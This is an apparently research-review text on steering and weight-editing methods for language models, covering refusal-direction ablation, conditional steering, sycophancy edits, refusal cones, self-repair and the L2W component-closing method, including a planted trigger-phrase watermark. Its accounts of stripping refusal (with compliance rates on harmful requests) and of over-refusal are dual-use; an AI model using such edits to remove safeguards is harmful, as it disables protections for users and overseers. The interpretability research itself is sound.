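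$$W'=W-\hat r\hat r^{\top}W.$$

Each column of $W$ is a vector that the matrix can add to the residual stream, and the edit removes the component along $\hat r$ from every column. For example, if $\hat r$ points along (2, 0, 1), a column (4, 2, 1) becomes (0.4, 2, −0.8).

Editing the weights this way gives exactly the same model as ablation at run time. To prove this, let $P=I-\hat r\hat r^{\top}$, which deletes the direction, so that $W'=PW$. Model A has the original weights, and a program applies $P$ to the residual stream after every write. Model B has the edited weights and runs without intervention.

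1. A token starts with the embedding $e$. In A, the program turns it into $Pe$. In B, the edited embedding matrix supplies $Pe$ directly.
2. Suppose the two streams are equal just before some later write, with value $x$, and $x$ has no component along $\hat r$. The attention or MLP step then computes the same vector $t$ in both models and passes it to the output matrix.
3. In A, the stream becomes $P(x+Wt)=Px+PWt$. Since $x$ has nothing along $\hat r$, $Px=x$, and the result is $x+W't$. In B, the stream also becomes $x+W't$.
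4. The new streams are equal and again have no component along $\hat r$, so the argument repeats up to the last layer, and the models assign the same probabilities to the next token.

If a layer also adds a constant vector, or bias, the edit must apply $P$ to the bias too. In the example, suppose a token starts at (1, 1, 0) and the unedited layer adds (3, 1, 1), for a total of (4, 2, 1). The edit changes each part to (0.2, 1, −0.4), and their sum is (0.4, 2, −0.8), as before.

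The third step relies on $Px=x$, which holds only if the edit covers every matrix that writes to the stream earlier. If it skips the embedding matrix, each token's embedding adds a component along $\hat r$ to the stream, and nothing removes it. The direction-based edits that Young tested skip this matrix, so they remove somewhat less than the full procedure does. Editing these matrices also can't exactly reproduce ablation at a single layer. To remove the direction from the stream at layer 15, the edit would have to change what layers 1 to 14 write, which would alter the inputs of the layers in between.

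The equivalence also fails when a block normalises its output before adding it to the stream. As Young points out, Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 all do this. If the output matrix produces $u$, the stream receives

$$\frac{\gamma\odot u}{\mathrm{rms}(u)},$$

where $\mathrm{rms}(u)$ is the root mean square of $u$'s coordinates, $\gamma$ is a learned list of gains, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Orthogonalisation makes $u$ perpendicular to $r$, but unequal gains can tilt it back. For example, $u=(1,1,-2)$ is perpendicular to $(2,0,1)$. With gains of (1, 1, 0.5) it becomes (1, 1, −1), whose dot product with $r$ is 1. If refusals survive the edit in such a model, the normalisation may be the cause, rather than anything about how the model represents refusal.

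Even with equal gains, the two methods would not be equivalent, because the weight edit shortens $u$ before the block's division, so the block divides by a smaller number. Suppose $u=(4,2,1)$ and $r$ is zero in the middle coordinate. The block normally adds 0.76 to the stream in that coordinate, but after the weight edit it adds 1.58. Run-time ablation of the stream deletes the component after the division, so the middle coordinate stays at 0.76.

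### Partial strength

The simplest way to limit damage is to delete only a fraction $s$ of the component:

$$x'=x-s\,\hat r\hat r^{\top}x.$$

With $s=0.5$, the flattering activation becomes (2.2, 2, 0.1) and the ordinary one becomes (0.4, 1, 0.7). The ordinary activation moves half as far as it does under full ablation, but half of the flattery signal also remains. Lowering the strength reduces both the damage and the intended effect, and it does not improve the direction itself. A negative $s$ amplifies the behaviour.

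The two kinds of edit are also not equivalent at partial strength. At half strength, editing the weights halves each contribution's component along the direction once. A run-time edit applied after every write to the stream halves the component of earlier contributions again each time, so after ten writes less than a thousandth of the first contribution's component is left. The same value of $s$ can therefore mean a mild edit in the weights and a nearly complete one at run time, and results for one do not carry over to the other.

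### Preserving lengths

Ablation shortens activations. In the example, it reduces the length of (4, 2, 1) from 4.58 to 2.19. Later layers' additions to the stream are then larger relative to what is already there.

Norm-preserving methods change only the angle between the activation and the direction. *Angular Steering* (2025) treats the older operations as special cases of rotation. If lengths stay fixed, ablation is a rotation to exactly 90 degrees from the direction, and addition is a rotation by some angle below 180 degrees. The flattering activation starts at about 29 degrees from $r$. Rotating it to 90 degrees at its original length gives (0.84, 4.18, −1.67). The middle coordinate doubles because the rotation removes the component along $r$ and scales up the rest of the activation to keep the length the same.

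Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether the length of activation vectors matters in seven models, using data on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers given activations rescaled to unit length recognised these concepts about as well as classifiers given the raw activations, while those given only the length did little better than chance. This supports rotating activations, since the concepts seem to be encoded in the angle.

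The length of the activations still affected how well the steered models wrote. Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations towards a concept until the cosine between them was 0.7, and compared keeping the original length with increasing it by 20%. The increase reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8, and changed scores on the steered behaviour by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Restoring the original length after plain addition made little difference. These results suggest that keeping the original length is not always the safest choice, but they are only indirect evidence about deletion because the experiments pushed activations towards a concept, and did so at one layer.

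Weight edits have a similar problem. Each row of $W$ produces one coordinate of the output, and orthogonalisation shortens some rows more than others. Norm-preserving versions scale each row back to its original length. Young explains this as a way to keep activations at the scale that later layers normally receive. But rescaling the rows can put some of the direction back. If $W$ is the identity matrix, orthogonalising it and restoring its row lengths turns the input (4, 2, 1) into about (0.89, 2, −0.89). The dot product with $r$ is then 0.89, about a tenth of its original value of 9, whereas plain orthogonalisation reduces it to zero.

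### Moving the component to its ordinary value

Plain ablation treats zero as the value that means the behaviour is absent. In the example, that value is really 0.6, the amount of $r$ in ordinary activations. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that zero is rarely the right reference point, because typical activations are far from it. Their method, affine concept editing, deletes the component and then adds back the ordinary amount:

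$$x'=x-\hat r\hat r^{\top}x+\hat r\hat r^{\top}\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation without the behaviour. The flattering activation (4, 2, 1) becomes (1.6, 2, −0.2), which contains 0.6 of $r$, and the ordinary state (1, 1, 1) does not move. Both averages now end up at (1, 1, 1).

Adding $\alpha r$ to this result sets the behaviour to a chosen level. For any prompt, the component has its ordinary average value at $\alpha=0$ and the value typical of the behaviour at $\alpha=1$. When the behaviour was refusal, Llama 3 8B edited with $\alpha=1$ declined even to list five things to consider before a career change. The scale is only approximate, as Marshall and colleagues got the most consistent control at $\alpha$ values of about −0.5 and 1.5.

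The strongest evidence for the affine correction comes from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network and one of ten open-weight models in which Marshall and colleagues tested refusal. Under plain ablation this network produced strings of digits and word fragments, but with the affine version it wrote coherent text. Llama 2, a transformer, had not needed the correction. The activations showed that plain ablation was a much stronger intervention in the recurrent network than in Llama 2, so the correction probably matters most where ordinary activations have a large component along the direction.

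With $\alpha=0$, this affine edit is the alternative that Dang and Ngo compared with centring, and the example shows why it changed more ordinary answers. The activation (2, 2, 2) is ordinary but twice as long as the average, and its coefficient along $r$ is 1.2. The affine edit reduces that coefficient to 0.6 and produces (0.8, 2, 1.4), whereas ablating $q=(1,-1,0)$ changes nothing. However, the affine edit also moves the flattering average further, by 2.24 instead of 1.41. The methods differ this much because the overlap $\omega$ is 0.77 here. When the overlap is close to zero, they are practically the same.

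### Acting only when a condition holds

Another way to protect ordinary activations is to leave them out of the edit altogether. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST, which uses two vectors. The behaviour vector $v$ changes what the model does, and the condition vector $c$ represents the kind of prompt on which it should do so. In its basic form the edit is

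$$x'=x+g(x)\,\alpha v,\qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |\cos(x,c)|>\theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold that the researcher picks by searching over layers and values. At some layers the comparison has to run the other way. Once a prompt meets the condition, the edit stays on for the rest of the response.

CAST was designed to add refusals on chosen topics, such as making an assistant for lawyers refuse everything except legal advice. Adding a refusal vector unconditionally to a small Qwen model made it refuse to name two countries that use the euro. When the vector was applied conditionally, the model answered, but it incorrectly listed the European Union as the first country.

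The same switch can control a deletion. In the example, $r$ can serve as the condition vector, with a threshold of 0.85. The flattering activation (4, 2, 1) has a cosine of 0.88 with $r$, so the program ablates it. The ordinary activations (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) both have a cosine of 0.77, so the program leaves them unchanged. A threshold on the amount of $r$, set at 1.1, halfway between the two averages, would wrongly edit (2, 2, 2), which is a reason to use the cosine.

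A yes-or-no switch applies either the full edit or none of it to a borderline prompt. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) replaces the switch with a steering strength that varies with the input. The paper criticises uniform steering for treating every input as if it showed the unwanted behaviour.

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) edits only some coordinates of the activation. It first selects the coordinates whose values reliably differ between examples with and without the behaviour. Then, at each token, it edits a selected coordinate only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted behaviour than under the desired one, treating the values in each set of examples as normally distributed.

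In the example, the second coordinate averages 1 in both sets, so the method never edits it. If the spreads are equal, the dividing line is at 2 for the first coordinate and 1.5 for the third. The activation (4, 2, 1) is above the line in its first coordinate and below it in its third, so the method subtracts $r$ only in the first, giving (2, 2, 1). Ungated subtraction would also have reduced the third coordinate to 0.

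On prompts that tend to draw toxic text, Gemma-3 4B wrote toxic continuations 6.52% of the time without steering. Under the same limit on lost ability, input-dependent scaling reduced this to 3.52%, and adding the coordinate gates reduced it to 0.48%. But when Fereidouni and colleagues used CAST to stop Qwen-3 1.7B mentioning a chosen concept, such as football or clouds, the gates lowered mentions only from 67% to 61% of the original level.

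The gates' success is a little surprising, since Elhage and colleagues' framework gives no reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to have meaning. Most of the benefit came from the check at each token, so smaller changes to activations that are already close to normal may account for much of it.

### Selective edits to the weights

A matrix applies the same linear rule to every input, so orthogonalisation can't include a threshold, but it can be modified to leave certain inputs unaffected. Young describes a method that collects a layer's inputs on prompts whose answers should stay the same, and finds the main directions $V$ in which those inputs lie. If $\Delta W$ is the planned change to the matrix, the method applies $\Delta W(I-VV^{\top})$ instead. Any input that lies entirely within those directions then produces the same output as before. However, if flattering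 and ordinary inputs share most of their directions, the constraint also blocks most of the intended edit.

Another approach changes some parts of a layer more than others. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, edit each attention head and each MLP neuron separately. For a component with output matrix $W$, the change is

$$\Delta W=\lambda\,\hat v\,\hat k^{\top},\qquad \hat k=\frac{W^{\top}\hat v}{\lVert W^{\top}\hat v\rVert},$$

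where $\hat v$ is the direction of the behaviour and $\lambda$ sets the size and sign of the edit. Orthogonalisation has this same form, with $\lambda=-\lVert W^{\top}\hat v\rVert$ for every component. Steer2Edit instead sets $\lambda$ according to how closely the component's average output lines up with the direction. Components with a weak alignment get $\lambda=0$ and stay exactly as they were.

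At equal performance on other tasks, editing the weights of selected components beat the best run-time steering method by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness, and it shortened the model's reasoning by 12.2% more. Because the rival methods worked at run time, these figures don't show how much of the gain came from choosing components and how much from editing the weights.

### Permanent edits and run-time interventions

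A run-time intervention adds little computation. In a 32-layer model with activations of 4,096 numbers, ablating after every attention and MLP step takes about a million operations per token, while a model with 7 billion parameters needs more than ten billion to produce that token. In practice, the difficulty is the software. Sun and colleagues point out that fast serving systems are built to run a fixed sequence of computations, and changing activations partway through departs from that sequence. An orthogonalised matrix is the same size as the original, so the edited model runs in any software that could run the original, at the same speed and with the same memory.

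Steering only under certain conditions adds computation and doesn't guarantee a better result. Wang and colleagues compared their over-refusal edit, written into the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat, with SCANS, a run-time method that uses a classifier to decide when to steer. The model answered 91.8% of XSTest's safe prompts with SCANS and 85.2% with the weight edit. But with SCANS it also complied with 6.5% of the unsafe prompts, compared with none for the weight edit, and its MMLU accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 47.2%. Wang and colleagues took the SCANS figures from the SCANS paper, so differences in testing may account for part of the gap.

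An operator can undo a run-time intervention by turning it off. A full weight edit cannot be reversed from the edited weights alone, because many different matrices $W$ give the same $W'$. Saving $\hat r$ and the row vector $\hat r^{\top}W$ makes the edit reversible, since adding $\hat r\hat r^{\top}W$ to $W'$ restores the original matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, that means saving 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Some tools use this to keep the edit in a separate file, which the user can load or leave out.

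A weight edit is part of the model, so it applies to every prompt and every downloaded copy, with no sign of it unless the publisher discloses it. A run-time intervention exists only in the program that applies it, and the operator can limit it to one layer, one group of users or one kind of request. Further training can make an orthogonalised matrix write along the direction again, but a program that ablates the direction from every activation would still remove whatever the new weights wrote there.

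## Whether a behaviour lies along a single direction

Most of the edits described so far delete or shift activations along one direction, so they work as intended only if one direction controls the behaviour. The main evidence that one direction controls refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues, who tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Deleting the refusal direction suppressed refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Some of the models had gone through preference training and others only through supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't seem to depend on how a model learned to refuse.

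### Why the test runs in both directions

Deleting a direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it, and adding the direction tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Either test can mislead on its own. Suppose a model flatters the user whenever at least one of two signals is strong. Adding one signal produces flattery, but deleting it may change nothing, because the other signal is still there. If the model instead flatters only when both signals are strong, deleting one stops the flattery, but adding one to an ordinary activation does not produce it.

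If a direction passes both tests, it alone is enough to control the behaviour, at least on the prompts tested. Other directions might control it equally well. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how to extract the direction, and most of the later challenges are about whether the direction is unique.

### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of by averaging. They adjusted a vector until it passed both tests while changing the model's answers to harmless prompts as little as possible. They then looked for whole regions of such vectors, in the form of a cone:

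$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\},$$

where the $b_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors and the weights $\lambda_i$ are not all zero. To check a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and deleted each in turn. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone performed worse as the number of dimensions grew, and larger models supported cones with more dimensions.

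A cone can exist even when the model's decision depends on a single direction. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the model flatters when their sum exceeds 3. The average activation is (2, 2) when it flatters and (1, 1) when it doesn't. Deleting the first coordinate of (2, 2) gives (0, 2), whose sum is 2, so the flattery stops. Adding 2 to the first coordinate of (1, 1) gives (3, 1), whose sum is 4, so the flattery starts. Deleting or adding to the second coordinate has the same effects, as does editing any direction between the two. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, but the model's decision depends only on the sum, and so only on the single direction (1, 1). With five coordinates, deleting one would remove only a fifth of the sum, which could leave it above the threshold. That may be why the weakest directions in larger cones did worse.

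Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether the directions act independently. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers take the outputs of earlier layers as input. The researchers found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, but deleting either one reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They then searched for directions without this interaction and found several that still reduced refusal when deleted. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of these together had a larger effect.

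Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. The experiments support separate contributions, but those contributions could still add up to one total. In the example, deleting the first coordinate leaves the second unchanged, and deleting both reduces the sum more than deleting either one alone.

Whether or not a behaviour lies along a single direction, having several directions to choose from helps make the edit more precise. Deleting the difference-in-means direction lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 70.8 to 63.3, while deleting a direction found by gradient descent lowered it only to 67.9.

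### Several similar directions

In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) obtained several directions with a self-organising map, a set of points trained to spread over the data so that each point represents one region. They fitted the map to activations from harmful prompts, then subtracted the average harmless activation from each point to get a direction. A map with one point settles close to the average of the data, so the difference in means is the simplest case of this method. Many of the directions were fairly similar to one another, unlike the perpendicular axes of a cone. In all eight models tested, deleting several of these directions suppressed refusal more than deleting the difference in means alone.

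Part of that advantage may come from how the researchers chose the directions. They searched for the combination that worked best on validation prompts, whereas the single direction was calculated from two averages. Deleting several directions also removes more information. In Llama 2 7B, the average distance of a harmful prompt's activation from the centre of its group fell from 5.85 to 1.25 after seven deletions. The edit therefore removed much of what distinguished the prompts from one another, as well as the signal for refusing them.

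### Recognising harm and refusing

Another difficulty is that the addition test can't distinguish the harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues found at different token positions, because adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests. This would happen if the model first represented a request as harmful and then refused it for that reason, since adding the harmfulness direction would also lead to refusal. Zhao and colleagues distinguished the two only by asking the model whether a request could cause harm.

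A reader of the researchers' post objected that the "refusal" direction in this test was making the model answer "No", which is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting words the model has learned to use when refusing. They also found that harmfulness directions varied between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation between harmfulness and refusal in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions diverge most in the late layers.

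This separation suggests that an edit to the refusal step could reduce over-refusal while leaving the model's recognition of harm intact. Fine-tuning experiments give this some support, since training models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on their internal signal of harmfulness. But a model that recognises harm and no longer acts on it is not safe, so the signal would need to be used in another way. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier that uses it to detect harmful prompts. In Qwen2, the classifier identified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to detect unsafe content.

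### Why one deletion can cover many directions

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also found many refusal directions, but adding any one of them had nearly the same effect. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of prompt, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions with missing information, and harmless requests that sound alarming. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

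Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the model refuse harmful and harmless prompts alike. In Gemma, at the selected strength, every direction produced refusal rates of at least 92% on both. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for the two to differ, but they also rose together at lower strengths. One exception was the direction for questions with missing information, which had almost no effect in Qwen 7B.

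The directions differed more in how the model refused than in how often. The one for missing information produced short expressions of confusion, while the one for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that it is not human. To explain the similar refusal rates, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a small number of features from a large learned set. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, and others in only one or a few.

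Deletion gave less uniform results. Across three models and 11 directions, 27 of the 33 deletions stopped fewer than a quarter of the refusals in a mixed test set. But deleting one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of prompt stopped between 70% and 87% of them, depending on the model.

A simplified calculation shows how a shared core could produce both results. Suppose the activation for refusal of kind $i$ is $s+t_i$, where $s$ is common to all kinds and $t_i$ is specific to one. Suppose also that all these vectors are equally long and mutually perpendicular. The cosine between any two kinds is then 0.5, the middle of the range in Gemma. Every direction contains some of $s$, so adding any of them at sufficient strength causes refusal. Deleting the direction of kind $i$ from an activation of another kind $j$, however, gives

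$$(s+t_j)-\tfrac12(s+t_i)=\tfrac12 s+t_j-\tfrac12 t_i,$$

which still contains half of $s$. Now average all 11 vectors. The average is $s+\bar t$, where $\bar t$ is the mean of the specific parts, and deleting it gives

$$(s+t_j)-(s+\bar t)=t_j-\bar t.$$

Removing $s$ removes the part that the 11 kinds of refusal share. Their activations still differ, but if $s$ is what makes the model refuse, those differences don't affect whether it refuses. A behaviour can therefore be represented along many directions and still be removed by editing only one.

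### Refusals that the direction does not control

Some refusals fall outside the core that these 11 kinds share. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals that followed from an instruction to refuse everything. They measured how many directions were needed to both induce and suppress each kind before adding more made little difference. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B.

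Deleting even five directions was not enough to remove refusals that the models had been instructed to give. Llama kept refusing, while Qwen's responses became less coherent. Deleting the direction for refusing harmful requests also did little to stop these instructed refusals.

This fits Arditi and colleagues' result for Llama 2 7B, whose default system prompt tells it to avoid harmful content. After the weight edit, the model complied with 79.9% of harmful test requests without that prompt but only 22.6% with it. They suggest that the edit left the model's ability to follow instructions intact. If so, someone who edits a model to reduce over-refusal may still be able to restrict it with ordinary instructions, for example to keep a customer-service assistant on topic.

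In models that reason in writing before they answer, refusal also depends on the written reasoning. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that steering the activations had less effect when this reasoning stayed fixed, and that reasoning written under steering still influenced the answer after the steering stopped. A behaviour removed by editing activations might therefore return through the written reasoning.

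### Sycophancy is easier to induce than to remove

Sycophancy is a harder target, partly because the word covers several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and praise for the user as separate behaviours. It also restricts its analysis to questions the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, because agreement on other questions may result from missing knowledge.

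The two tests can give very different results for sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) extracted a set of directions for each of several forms of it. Adding eight directions to neutral activations reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for one form and 86% for another, but deleting the directions from sycophantic runs changed the behaviour by less than 7%. The proposed explanation is that the model carries the same signal in more than one way, as in the example where either of two signals is enough to cause flattery. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) describes a similar imbalance along a single direction, where steering towards sycophancy worked more readily than steering away from it.

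### Sycophancy in one weight matrix

Noël (2026), in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, gives the strongest evidence for a small target. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts,

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each part measures how much of the vector $v_i$ the input contains, multiplies that amount by the number $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along $u_i$. The part with the largest $\sigma_i$ is dominant. In ten of eleven open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, Noël traced sycophancy to the dominant part, or few parts, of one MLP matrix. Shrinking the dominant part made the model choose the user's answer steadily less often when it had to pick from fixed options. Amplifying it produced sycophancy on neutral prompts.

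Shrinking the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of a weight matrix $W$ to zero is closely related to the weight edits used for refusal. Since $u_1^{\top}W=\sigma_1v_1^{\top}$, it is the same as orthogonalising $W$ against its first left singular vector $u_1$. The edit changes only that matrix, so it is far smaller than full weight orthogonalisation.

A small edit can still have broad effects. Noël finds the target from the weights alone, without comparing sycophantic and candid responses, so other functions may depend on the same part of the matrix. Strong compression affected the models' capabilities, and Noël derives a limit on how strong the edit can safely be. Within such limits, the edit can reduce sycophancy and improve reasoning, as it did in the small model Gemma 4 E2B. The single matrix may not be the only place to intervene. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026),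 as its title indicates, places sycophancy in a different part of the layer.

### Steering towards a sceptic

Sycophancy can also be reduced without using its own direction. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared a vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers with existing vectors for the roles of sceptic, devil's advocate and judge. Other researchers had made the role vectors from responses the model wrote while playing each role. The test had 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Each question was shown with the answers in both orders, because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time.

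Their main measure was the log-odds of the user's answer,

$$\log p(\text{user's answer})-\log p(\text{other answer}).$$

Before steering, the log-odds of agreeing with the user averaged 1.01 in Gemma 2 27B and 3.00 in Qwen 3 32B, or odds of about 3 to 1 and 20 to 1. The table shows how much each vector changed the log-odds and, in percentage points, the share of questions on which the model sided with the user.

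| Vector | Gemma, log-odds | Gemma, share | Qwen, log-odds | Qwen, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for sycophancy | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Sceptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |

On average, the three roles had 68% of the direct vector's effect on the log-odds in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. In Gemma, the roles lowered the share of sycophantic choices slightly more than the direct vector did. In Qwen, they lowered it by an average of 13 points, compared with 21 for the direct vector, which still left Qwen siding with the user on about 63% of questions.

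The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the direct sycophancy vector, with absolute cosines below 0.17. They therefore reduced sycophancy mostly by changing activations in other directions. In Qwen, some of the effect may have come simply from disturbing the model, because random vectors of the same strength lowered the log-odds by 0.76 on average, but in Gemma they had little effect. A role's name also did not reliably predict its effect. Steering towards "scientist" reduced sycophancy in Gemma, while steering away from it reduced sycophancy in Qwen.

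A sceptical model might disagree with users who are right. To check, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true claims and eight false ones. It answered all 16 correctly with the sceptic or judge vector, as it did with the direct vector. With the devil's advocate vector, three answers were unclear. This is reassuring but limited evidence that the model stays accurate when the user is right, since it comes from eight true claims and one model. The unsteered model had corrected all eight false claims, so the test could reveal new errors but not whether steering reduced sycophancy about facts.

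Together, the two approaches suggest that sycophancy is easier to reduce than to remove entirely. Noël's result does not rule out reducing it with a permanent weight edit small enough to spare other abilities. The role vectors change the model's general stance towards the user, not just its sycophancy, and Kelkar and colleagues did not test how this affects other abilities.

Sycophancy may also overlap with a useful behaviour. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats sycophancy about facts as one form of a broader tendency to revise answers in response to information in the prompt. It finds that sycophancy and this broader tendency depend partly on the same weights in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Removing those weights could therefore make the model slower to accept a valid correction.

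## Testing the edited model and cutting again

A single edit can weaken a behaviour without ending it, because other parts of the model can produce the same behaviour in another form. *From Latents to Wires* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example, in which the researchers tried to stop Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, from saying who it was. They switched off the parts of the model that produced the name "Qwen", but when asked again, the model named Alibaba, the company that develops Qwen. The identity claim disappeared only after they switched off more parts. Their method, L2W (short for "latents to wires"), automates this cycle of testing and cutting.

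### Why a behaviour comes back

Part of the explanation may be self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for some of the loss when an earlier part stops working. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output for other prompts, then measured how far this lowered the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the model's top answer.

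When a layer was cut, the answer's logit fell by much less than that layer had contributed. After a cut at layer 18, for example, attention in layer 20 raised the same answer's logit more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. For cuts in the middle of the model, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

Self-repair also occurs after much smaller cuts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, while running several families of models on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied widely from one token to the next, and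 sometimes the model predicted the word better without the head.

Perhaps 30% of this repair comes from the final normalisation, without any other component responding. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains.

Layers also counteract one another in unedited models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven open-weight model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, and the correction grew or shrank with the earlier layer's contribution. Suppose one layer writes 1.0 along a direction and the next subtracts 0.3. Removing the first contribution also removes the correction, so the residual stream loses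 0.7 instead of 1.0.

These experiments measured internal signals and next-word prediction, so they are only indirect evidence about behaviours such as refusal or flattery. They also removed the whole output of a component, whereas directional ablation removes one direction. Ablation at every layer prevents later layers from restoring that direction, but those layers could still produce the behaviour through a different direction.

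### How L2W finds and closes components

L2W works on components: attention heads, single MLP channels and, in some models, experts, which are sub-networks that the model selects between for each token. Closing a component means setting its output to zero for every token, which removes more from that component than directional ablation would. But L2W leaves all other components unchanged, whereas full weight orthogonalisation changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

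The user describes the target in words, writes instructions for a judge, and supplies three sets of prompts. Target prompts draw out the behaviour. Ten capability prompts test language, reasoning, writing, coding and knowledge. Held-out prompts stay out of the search and test the result afterwards. Jin and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and also to pick out the words that reveal the target. The search then repeats the following steps:

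1. The model answers every target prompt, and the judge flags the answers that still show the target. If there are none, the search stops.
2. In each flagged answer, Claude marks the earliest words that settle the matter. In "I am sorry, but I cannot", this is "sorry", because the later words may simply follow from it.
3. The program scores the components of one layer by how strongly each pushed the model towards the marked words.
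4. It closes the top-scoring candidates one at a time and reruns all the target prompts. A closure passes if it clears at least one flagged answer without increasing their total number. It can also pass by clearly weakening the model's preference for the marked word without causing a new failure.
5. All the closures that passed take effect together, and the model answers the target prompts again. The search starts in the late layers and works towards the early ones.

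The scores in step 3 come from a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, it supplies a matrix $J_\ell$ that approximates what the rest of the model does to the residual stream. If $w_t$ is the row of the output matrix for token $t$, the direction at layer $\ell$ that pushes the model towards writing $t$ is

$$v_\ell(t)=\frac{J_\ell^{\top}w_t}{\lVert J_\ell^{\top}w_t\rVert}.$$

Let $h_c$ be what component $c$ writes to the stream just before the marked token, and $\bar h_c$ the average of what it writes at the matching point in comparison answers that don't show the target. The component's score is

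$$\delta_c=v_\ell(t)^{\top}\big(h_c-\bar h_c\big).$$

Like the difference in means, the subtraction removes whatever the two cases share. If one head pushes towards "Qwen" by 3.0 when the model names itself and by 2.8 in the comparison answers, its score is only 0.2. A head that pushes by 1.5 and 0.1 scores 1.4, so the program tries the second head first.

Closing a component may fix a failure on one prompt but cause one on another. The rule in step 4 allows this because the new failure indicates where to search next. Some closures may no longer be necessary by the end, so the program reopens the lowest-scoring components in groups and reruns the target and capability prompts. A group stays open only if the model gives no additional target answers and passes at least as many capability prompts. Otherwise, the program looks for a part of the group that it can reopen safely.

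### A watermark in a known place

To check whether L2W cuts in the right place, Jin and colleagues first put a behaviour into Qwen3.5-4B. They trained the model to answer "YES" when asked whether two visibly different strings were equal, but only if the prompt contained the phrase "harbor copper violin". This behaviour can serve as a watermark that lets someone who knows the phrase identify the model. The training changed only eight MLP channels, all in layer 30.

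L2W closed nine components, all in layer 30, and then reopened eight. The remaining one was among the eight implanted channels. Closing it alone removed the watermark on every target and held-out prompt, and the model still passed all ten capability prompts.

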